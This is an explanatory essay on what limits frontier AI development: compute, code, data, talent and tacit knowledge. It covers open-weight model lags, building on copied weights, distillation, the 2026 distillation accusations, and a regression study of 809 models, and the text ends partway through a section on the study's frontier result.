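# What limits frontier AI: code, computing power, data or talent

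## What it means for an input to limit AI capability

A frontier model is an AI model whose general capability is at or near the highest that any developer has reached at a given date. Building one takes computing power, algorithms and code, training data, skilled people, and much unwritten know-how. Researchers disagree about which of these limits developers. The answer affects how fast AI will advance and what a government could do to slow it.

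### How developers make a frontier model

Developers first gather data, including text, images, audio and computer code, much of it from the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and convert the rest into a form a model can learn from. In the next phase, pretraining, a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on this data. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant.

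Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on worked examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of the answer. Bengio and colleagues report that post-training takes a moderate amount of computing and a great deal of labour, and that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from this phase and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Serving the model to customers then occupies chips for as long as people use it.

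That sequence leaves out most of what developers spend on computing for research. Before a final training run, a developer tries ideas at various scales, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of three companies' research computing spending that went to the final runs of released models. It was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 22.6% and 12.3% at MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers whose stock-market filings gave the totals. The final runs' share of the actual computation was probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

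### The inputs

- Compute is computing power, either as a total of operations (FLOP) or as the capacity of the chips available (FLOP per second). Training compute goes into the run or runs that produce one finished model, research compute into experiments.
- Algorithms and code are the design of the model, the method of training it, and the software that keeps thousands of chips working together.
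- Data includes scraped text, examples that people write or label, synthetic data that other models generate, and the practice tasks that reinforcement learning needs.
- People are the researchers and engineers, and also the workers who label data.
- Unwritten know-how, or tacit knowledge, is what people pick up by doing the work together and what papers and code do not fully convey.

The effects of better algorithms and better data are hard to measure separately. Researchers usually define algorithmic progress as the fall over time in the training compute needed for a fixed capability, and better data lowers that number just as better algorithms do. An essay in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI argues that data may account for most of the fall. "Effective compute" has the same problem, because it is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from both.

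### When an input binds

An input limits AI capability if adding more of it alone would raise what a developer can achieve and the developer could not cheaply compensate for losing it by using other inputs. Both conditions must hold. For example, more examples from human writers may well improve a model, but if a developer can generate synthetic examples of the same quality at very little cost, losing the writers would do little harm, so their work does not limit capability.

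Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and 8,000 chips, and every research project needs exactly one researcher and 100 chips. Economists call this requirement fixed proportions. The laboratory has enough researchers for 100 projects but enough chips for only 80, so it completes 80 and 20 researchers have nothing to run. Hiring another 100 researchers would still leave it with 80 projects. Doubling its chips instead would raise the total to 100, and the number of researchers would then be the limit.

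The inputs might instead multiply. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) borrows a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in software is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling the number of researchers without adding chips multiplies output by 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The table starts both cases at 80 projects.

| | Fixed proportions | Inputs multiply |
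|---|---|---|
| 100 researchers, 8,000 chips | 80 | 80 |
| Twice the researchers | 80 | 117 |
| Twice the chips | 100 | 109 |
| Twice both | 160 | 160 |
| Half the chips | 40 | 59 |

If output is the product of the inputs, each raised to an exponent, more of any input helps. Whether an input is a limit then depends on how much it would cost to make up for a shortage with other inputs. A laboratory that lost half its chips could get back to 80 projects by hiring 76% more researchers, which might or might not be cheap. If the inputs had to be used in fixed proportions, no number of extra researchers would make up for the lost chips. The 76% figure rests on assumed exponents, and how far people and compute can replace each other in AI research is disputed.

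The fixed-proportions laboratory is in balance when it has 80 researchers and 8,000 chips. Adding more of either input alone does nothing, while losing some of either reduces output. Well-run companies will tend towards this point. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to expand its research compute in proportion. An outsider then sees both inputs grow together and has trouble telling which one mattered.

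### What people mistake for a binding input

Compute is the largest expense at the developers whose accounts are open to view, but an input's share of spending is a poor measure of how much it limits capability. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Its revenue of $16.286 billion and operating loss of $693 million imply that this was about 53% of operating costs. At MiniMax, compute made up 57% of expenses in the first three quarters of 2025 and staff 15%, according to figures Epoch AI compiled. Some of that compute serves customers and does not help develop the next model. A large expense also means that the input was available to buy. Anthropic's compute expense nearly quadrupled in a year, which would be hard to do with an input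 that nobody was selling. Losing a dozen engineers who know how to keep a giant training run from failing could stop the work, even though their pay would barely show in the accounts.

Nor is the binding input necessarily the factor that explains most of the variation between models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark. Technical advances that the whole field shared accounted for only 3% to 10% of the differences in score, depending on the sample. Yet over the same period those advances cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5. The two results are compatible. An improvement that everyone adopts at about the same time leaves few differences between models, however much all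 of them depend on it. (The same regression attributes most of the rise in the very best scores to compute.)

The factors that set firms apart can differ from those that limit AI capability. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of a unit of compute as small developers did, and the Chinese company DeepSeek 2.3 times as much. Microsoft's efficiency set it apart, but it did not have the best model. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had the top score in the last part of the period, with an estimated 5,000 times the training compute of the leading model in the first part. Conversely, if every leading firm runs short of the same chips, the shortage limits all of them but does not explain the differences between them.

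Finally, the limiting input can mean the one that a government can most easily control. Bengio and colleagues note that pretraining is particularly sensitive to policies on access to compute or training data, while data labelling responds more to labour costs and rules on cross-border contracting. Chips are easier to regulate than ideas because officials can count them at a border, but this doesn't show that developers are short of them. Chips may also become harder to regulate, since the same report finds that spreading training over several data centres has made many projects less dependent on large, centralised facilities.

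This matters for a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed halt to, or upper limit on, some kind of AI development. Limiting an input that does not bind changes little. In the laboratory with 100 researchers and 8,000 chips, under fixed proportions, a law that removed 20 researchers would leave output at 80 projects. A limit on an input that inspectors cannot observe, such as know-how, is hard to check however tightly that input binds. A compute cap, which is a legal limit on the operations a developer may use or the chips it may hold, is easier to check because chips are visible. But it slows AI only to the extent that compute binds for the developers and the kind of work its drafters want to stop.

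### Three tasks, with different developers and time spans

Pushing the frontier means building a model more capable than any that exists. Nobody can look up how to do it, so the developer has to search, and the search is expensive. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, on software innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Identifying these takes large experiments. The leader also can't use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, as a shortcut, because no stronger model exists.

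A developer that is catching up has an easier search than the leaders, although they keep advancing. It knows that what they have done is possible, and Denain and Wu list other ways it can learn from them: publications and rumours, data generated by the leaders' models, and analysis of how those models behave. If followers can therefore skip experiments, a larger share of their research compute should go to final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits this prediction, as does Anthropic's statement that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. Z.ai's 12.3%, close to OpenAI's share, does not fit. With only three companies and wide error bars, the evidence is inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

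Reaching a fixed older capability, such as that of the best model of 2023, takes less compute every year. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest amount of compute with which a major developer's model reached a modest score on MMLU-Pro (15%, after a correction for guessing). It fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and nearly 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Some of that fall may be an artefact, because the usual count leaves out the compute behind any larger model that helped to train the small one. Even so, a group with a fixed goal may find after a few years that its existing chips no longer limit it. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI judged that capabilities appearing at the frontier were likely to be widely available in less than a year.

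The claim that "compute is the bottleneck" is therefore incomplete until someone adds for whom, and over what period.

The same input can limit one company more than another. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A rich company can therefore expand by outbidding other users even when the world's stock of chips is fixed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, by Epoch AI's count. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year. OpenAI could absorb a rise in chip prices that might end MiniMax's programme.

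Which inputs limit capability depends on the period considered, because almost every input is fixed over a month and almost none over five years. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, against compute costs of $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. That money cannot produce a new data centre by the following quarter, since one that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The scarce input can also change as the technology does. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects engineering to become less of a bottleneck over the next few years as AI coding agents improve, so that good ideas count for more relative to good execution. If that is right, a careful finding about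 what limited AI in 2024 could be wrong for 2027.

### The kinds of evidence

Regressions across models relate benchmark scores to training compute, release date and developer. They can cover hundreds of models, but they record what developers chose to do, while whether an input is binding depends on what would have happened had it alone changed. No dataset of released models shows how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the methods of its day. The data are also sparse for the models that matter most. Makers of closed models rarely disclose their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues rely on outside estimates for several of the largest. Their main findings hold without those models, but their analysis also excludes reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering and have driven much recent progress. The Epoch AI essay surveys estimates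 of how much software efficiency improves each year, which range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold once the error bars are included.

Experiments can supply the missing comparison, since a researcher can change one input and hold the rest constant, but outsiders can afford only small ones. The same essay discusses training experiments that stopped at 10^18 FLOP, whose results the researchers extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP.

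A natural experiment occurs when an outside event changes the supply of one input and leaves the others mostly unchanged. The main case is the US export controls that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Their effect is hard to isolate because developers respond to them. They can stockpile chips beforehand, rent them abroad or put more effort into efficiency. There is also no way to observe how AI in China would have developed without the controls.

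Reproductions are attempts by an outside group to match a leading model or method without the originator's help. A success shows that whatever the group lacked was not essential for that task, but it is hard to establish what the group did without. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher model, BERT, with 3% of the compute. But DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT, and the 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT. Anyone reproducing a result knows from the start that it is possible, which the originator did not know. Groups that fail also have little reason to publish their attempts.

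A laboratory's staff know most about what limits its progress, but they have trade secrets to protect and a commercial interest in the answer. The closest thing to an outside inspection came in 2026, when the evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, with access to internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to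 AI assistance. Tadepalli, starting from the same report, puts the share below half after allowing for growth in research compute. Readers cannot fully check either figure because, as the report discloses, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

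## What a copy of a model's weights, code or answers provides

A developer that is short of some input can sometimes make up for it by downloading a rival's weights, obtaining its code, or putting questions to its model and training on the answers. Weights are enough to run a model and to alter it. Code is the software for training a model or serving it to users, without the model itself. Answers let a developer teach some of one model's skills to another. The cases of 2026 mostly suggest that a copy is not enough to build the next model. If it were, a single leak could erase a leader's advantage. Companies made good products from copies, but only by adding a great deal of their own compute, data and engineering.

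### Weights

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run it without the developer's permission or oversight. That can take many chips. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has 1.04 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fill the memory of 13 Nvidia H100 chips, and users' conversations need more memory.

The holder can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further for a chosen purpose) or continue its training on a large scale. Fine-tuning can remove safety behaviour as well as add skills. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that removing the safeguards from a recent model by Zhipu (also called Z.ai) costs a few thousand dollars in compute. A developer can't recall weights it has released.

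Someone with a copy of a model's weights starts from that model's level of capability, which for open-weight models is some months behind the best closed ones. The weights do not show how the developer arrived at them. The file contains no training data, no record of failed experiments and no software for the next training run.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, and in May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Epoch AI had measured a lag of about three months in October 2025, but the change may not be meaningful,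 since the uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

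Open-weight models have become closer to closed models in performance on cyber tasks. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

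A single strong release can make the gap look smaller than it is. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to front-end coding tests in which it beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Government testers then found it significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was six months behind overall. The House committees nevertheless argue that a six-month lag is no longer a safe assumption in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Zhipu's newest model could build exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release as too dangerous five months earlier. But that is still a lag of five months, in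 line with the other estimates.

All these figures describe companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which train open-weight models with their own sizeable computing budgets. A group that only downloads one of these models lacks the means to make its successor.

### Building on another company's weights

The House committees spent seven months investigating how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. They looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding projects and taking inventory, and that the committees found such models attract firms because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough.

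Cursor published its method in the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The team compared several base models, chose Kimi K2.5, and continued its pretraining on a large body of data, most of it code. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted each coding problem several times inside a replica of the Cursor product and the training made the better attempts more likely. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved when Cursor ran the tests in its own software.

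| | Kimi K2.5 (the base) | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

On CursorBench, the further training closed most of the gap between an open-weight model and one of the best closed ones. But Cursor drew that benchmark from its own engineers' work and trained the model in the same environment, so the largest gain should appear there. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 shows almost no gain over the 73.0 that Moonshot itself reported for Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 is evidence that a company can bring copied weights close to the frontier in one field. It provides little evidence about general capability, which Cursor was not trying to improve.

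Cursor also used a lot of computing power to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2. A Cursor executive said that roughly a quarter of the finished model's training compute came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If both figures are right, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, close to the 2.1 × 10^25 that Epoch AI estimates for the original GPT-4. The extra compute appears to have helped. In a trial, Cursor continued pretraining a smaller model at three levels of compute, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had learned more during pretraining earned higher rewards during reinforcement learning.

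The one-quarter figure understates what Cursor saved, because it covers the training of the base model but not Moonshot's experiments. Denain and Wu's figures for other developers suggest that such experiments cost several times as much as the final training runs. Using copied weights therefore saved Cursor a large research expense, but it still had to spend heavily on training. A company without the money or chips for that training could still have fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 cheaply, but there is no reason to expect the same result.

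A company can also build more than one product on the same copy. Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on the same version of Kimi K2.5, ranked third on an independent index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. To get a better base model, however, a company has to wait for another release, which may not come, or train its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes Alibaba as keeping its best models closed and Meta as wavering, and the House committees say that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). It is also training a new model with SpaceXAI.

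### Code

Companies often publish some of their code, and a training program may be surprisingly short. They usually leave out the data, many of the settings, the software that runs the cluster, and the tests they use to judge progress. Cursor's report is more open than most, so it is a good guide to how much training requires besides code.

Cursor describes its pretraining data only as a large mix dominated by code. Without that mix, the same program would produce a different model.

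Whether training works can depend on the settings. Cursor stores some numbers in 4 bits to save compute, and attaches scale factors to keep them accurate. Training broke down when a whole array of numbers shared one scale factor, but worked when each token (a word or part of a word) had its own. A fast, approximate method of division also made training fail after roughly a hundred steps in the 4-bit format, but not in an 8-bit format. Someone who read only the final code would see which method Cursor chose but not that the alternative fails. These routines also target a single generation of Nvidia chips, so a group with different hardware would have to write and test its own.

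Reinforcement learning for coding requires computers for the model to work on. Cursor's internal platform manages hundreds of thousands of small virtual computers in each cluster and can start more than 500 a second. The training run used AI chips in three regions and ordinary processors in four, and it continued when some supporting services failed. A copy of this software would be of limited use to a group without similar facilities and the engineers to operate them.

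Finally, a developer needs to know which experiments worked. Cursor tests its models on CursorBench, a set of coding tasks it keeps private so that no model can train on them. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. An outsider with Cursor's training program but without these tests would find it harder to choose between two versions of a model.

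Developers can choose to publish what they know, which narrows the gap with their rivals. Cursor has released some of its low-level routines and warned readers in its report about the failures described above, so a rival can now avoid those failures without having to discover them first.

Leaks can help show how useful code is to a competitor. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a file that let outsiders reconstruct the source. According to *Inside Claude Code*, an intern at another company posted more than 512,000 lines of it, and developers copied the code over 40,000 times before Anthropic took it down. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) said the leak gave competitors a detailed roadmap of unreleased features. VentureBeat (2026) called it "a literal blueprint" for building a commercially viable agent.

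The leaked code was the program that connects Claude to a user's files and tools. It did not include Claude's weights or the software for training them. The best later evidence on what rivals did comes from *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents. *Harness Engineering* found that Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, had moved closer to Claude Code's design and adopted its plugin format. But a plugin format has to be public for anyone to write plugins, so OpenAI could have copied it without the leak. The study does not attribute these changes to the leak. None of these accounts identifies a competitor whose model became more capable because of the leaked code.

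Code for training models may be worth more. xAI alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI had benefited from such code after former xAI employees took source code and other secrets with them to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced the thefts or that the employees used the secrets at OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Federal judge dismisses xAI trade secrets lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she dismissed it again in June, this time without permission to amend.

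Those rulings concern what xAI could plead, so they don't prove that the code was useless. The law firm Beck Reed Riden explains in *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* that an outsider may be unable to establish whether stolen code contributed to a model's capability without deep access to the defendant's systems. A rival could therefore benefit from stolen training code without leaving public evidence. The value of a complete training codebase to a well-equipped competitor remains unknown.

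### How distillation works

A developer that can't get a model's weights or code may still be able to use the model and collect its answers as training data for another model. This is called distillation, and the usual procedure has four steps.

1. The developer collects prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as mathematics problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them.
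3. It discards bad answers where it has a way to check them.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time.

Distillation, in its original, stricter sense, trains a student model to match the probabilities a teacher model calculates for every possible next token. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give 95% to Canberra and 3% to Sydney. Customers of a closed model generally see only the text it produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights can calculate all the probabilities, so a copy also allows better distillation.

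In the best-known demonstration, DeepSeek used answers from its reasoning model R1 to train several sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The training set held about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI compiled the scores on two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
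|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student has nearly as many active parameters (those a model uses for any one token) as its teacher, R1, and it kept 91% of R1's AIME score. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, kept 36%. How much ability a student keeps also depends heavily on the subject. The smallest student solved 84% of the MATH problems, but on GPQA it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Judging it by MATH alone would therefore overstate how much of R1's ability it kept.

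As with DistilBERT, the low cost of this step doesn't include the cost of the models it depended on. Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the student models, and DeepSeek had paid to develop R1.

### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the broad capabilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. That would narrow the gap between rich and poor developers but not close it, because in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

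There is little evidence for this guess. In the R1 experiment, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH, which suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to the overall saving. Two broader comparisons give more moderate figures. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in data. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to OpenAI's smaller GPT-5-mini, which is probably a distilled model, in only 56% of comparisons, though GPT-5-mini does considerably worse on some benchmarks. The first comparison measures data and the second model size, and neither converts neatly into compute.

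Epoch AI adds several caveats. Small students lose a lot of capability, as the R1 table shows, and it doubts that a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of skills. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use. Mowshowitz suspects this of Kimi K3, which he calls "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain that model's weak results on difficult cyber tasks. Leading companies can also withhold their strongest models or offer them only to selected customers. Strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer that distils will probably still need the practice environments and compute for it.

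On its own, distillation only helps a developer catch up with the leader. The developer could use the time saved to try to overtake the leader, but it would then need the same resources as every other frontier developer.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models on an industrial scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges focused on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

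Anthropic identified the companies from account data and technical traces that it has not published in full. It also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses the campaigns to argue for export controls on chips. The House committees say that federal investigations also found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest American models' outputs. Part of the dispute is over what counts as misconduct. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and Fortune (2026) noted that it is hard to say where standard industry practice begins. Epoch AI mentions hearing suggestions that Anthropic's own models might have learned from DeepSeek's output, but offers no evidence for them.

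Further accusations came in September, when Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

Even if every count is accurate, how much the companies gained is uncertain. Anthropic says that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would give MiniMax at least 100 billion tokens, enough to improve its post-training noticeably. On the same assumption, DeepSeek would have obtained about 1.5 billion, less than half of what it used to distil R1 into the Qwen models. But volume is an imperfect measure of the gain. Anthropic says that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and a developer can use grades to guide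 reinforcement learning, which goes beyond imitation. Anthropic also argues that distilling on this scale requires advanced chips. If so, the answers supplement a developer's computing power rather than replace it.

### What happened when access became harder

Cutting off the supply of answers and watching what follows would provide better evidence. Something like this happened in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened their safeguards. Such safeguards generally include detecting suspicious patterns of use, verifying customers more strictly, sharing warnings between companies and making answers less useful as training data.

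Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but delayed it, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. One of them partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). New US limits on overseas computing could push the release into 2027.

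If the account is right, a leading Chinese developer relied on its rivals' answers so much that losing them disrupted its schedule. But the account relies on one anonymous source for the cause of the delay, and nobody has said how many weeks the safeguards delayed the release. GLM-5.5 is also about four times the size of the model on which Z.ai built its previous release, so it could have been late for other reasons.

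Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer can replace one teacher model with another, though with some delay. Constantin reports that a person familiar with the company told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work and that it had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Moonshot did not immediately comment. Stricter rules at two companies will delay a follower more than stop it, as long as one strong model remains easy to query.

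Z.ai tried a new design instead. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says the design lets the model match others with two to three trillion. If independent tests confirm this, better algorithms made up for some of what the delayed model was meant to provide.

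## Computing power for training

The argument that training compute limits frontier developers starts from the finding that models trained with more compute make fewer errors, by an amount developers can roughly predict. Leading developers have therefore enlarged their biggest training runs year after year, at great cost. The most detailed statistical study also attributes most of the best models' performance to compute. But it probably overestimates compute's share at the frontier, and in 2025 capability rose quickly even though the best models' training compute grew little.

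### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to its training compute. In the simplest version, log(error) = a + b × log(compute), where b is negative. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the remaining error by the same percentage, which would be 11% if b were −0.05. Steady progress from scale alone therefore requires exponential growth in compute.

Researchers usually calculate training compute as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. A more detailed scaling law has separate terms for weights and tokens, plus an error that remains however large both become. Developers fit scaling laws to results from small, cheap models to predict how a much larger one will perform, as MIT EECS's *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* explains.

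The trend seems to have held for GPT-4.5, one of the largest models. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, so they differed a lot in compute and probably little in technique. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow used these models to estimate how much better GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, given ten times the pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 matched or slightly beat this estimate.

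As of November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Developers have used more and better chips and trained models for longer. Their training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and they would be unlikely to keep paying that unless they expected more compute to give them better models. The growth figure is less certain for recent models because Epoch AI has limited data on closed models released after early 2025.

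### The study of 809 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of technique. They fitted this equation to their 809 models:

log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The score, y, is a model's MMLU-Pro result corrected for guessing, and its log-odds are ln(y / (1 − y)). Log-odds are useful because, unlike percentages, they have no upper limit. Ten times the compute adds 0.789 to the log-odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%, or from 85% to 93%.

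The period term captures advances that the whole field shared, and the developer term captures a company's advantage over small developers. The remainder is specific to each model.

Any of these terms can be converted into an equivalent multiple of compute with the formula M = 10^(δ/β), where δ is the term and β is the coefficient on compute, 0.789. For the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, δ is 0.692, so M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. The shared advances since the first period, which ended in September 2023, therefore had the same effect as using about 7.5 times as much compute.

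The same formula gives Nvidia a factor of about 61 relative to small developers, the highest of any company and slightly above Microsoft's. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from those for small developers, so little can be learned from the regression about the techniques of the companies that matter most at the frontier. Among models from a single developer, after allowing for period, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th.

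To explain progress at the frontier, Mertens and colleagues compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, GPT-4.5. By their accounting, scale explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. They also compared the smallest models from major developers that passed the 15% threshold, initially Google's Flan UL2 and later Nvidia's Minitron 4B. The table gives each factor's contribution to the change in log-odds. Its columns do not sum exactly because of rounding.

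| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
| Scale | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared advances | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiarities of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Shared advances contributed the same amount in both columns, but they look minor in the first because compute grew so much more. In the second, the score is nearly constant, so better technique shows up as a saving in compute and the shared advances look important. The shared gain of 7.5-fold and a developer gain of about 10-fold multiply to about 75-fold, which is more than enough to account for the 50-fold fall in compute.

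How the models were chosen also matters, because choosing the highest scorers tends to favor models with a lot of compute, while choosing the smallest model that passes a threshold favors efficient ones. Good technique lets small developers manage with less compute, but frontier developers combine it with all the compute they can get.

### Problems with the frontier result

The 5,000-fold growth in compute depends on just two models, and there are problems with both.

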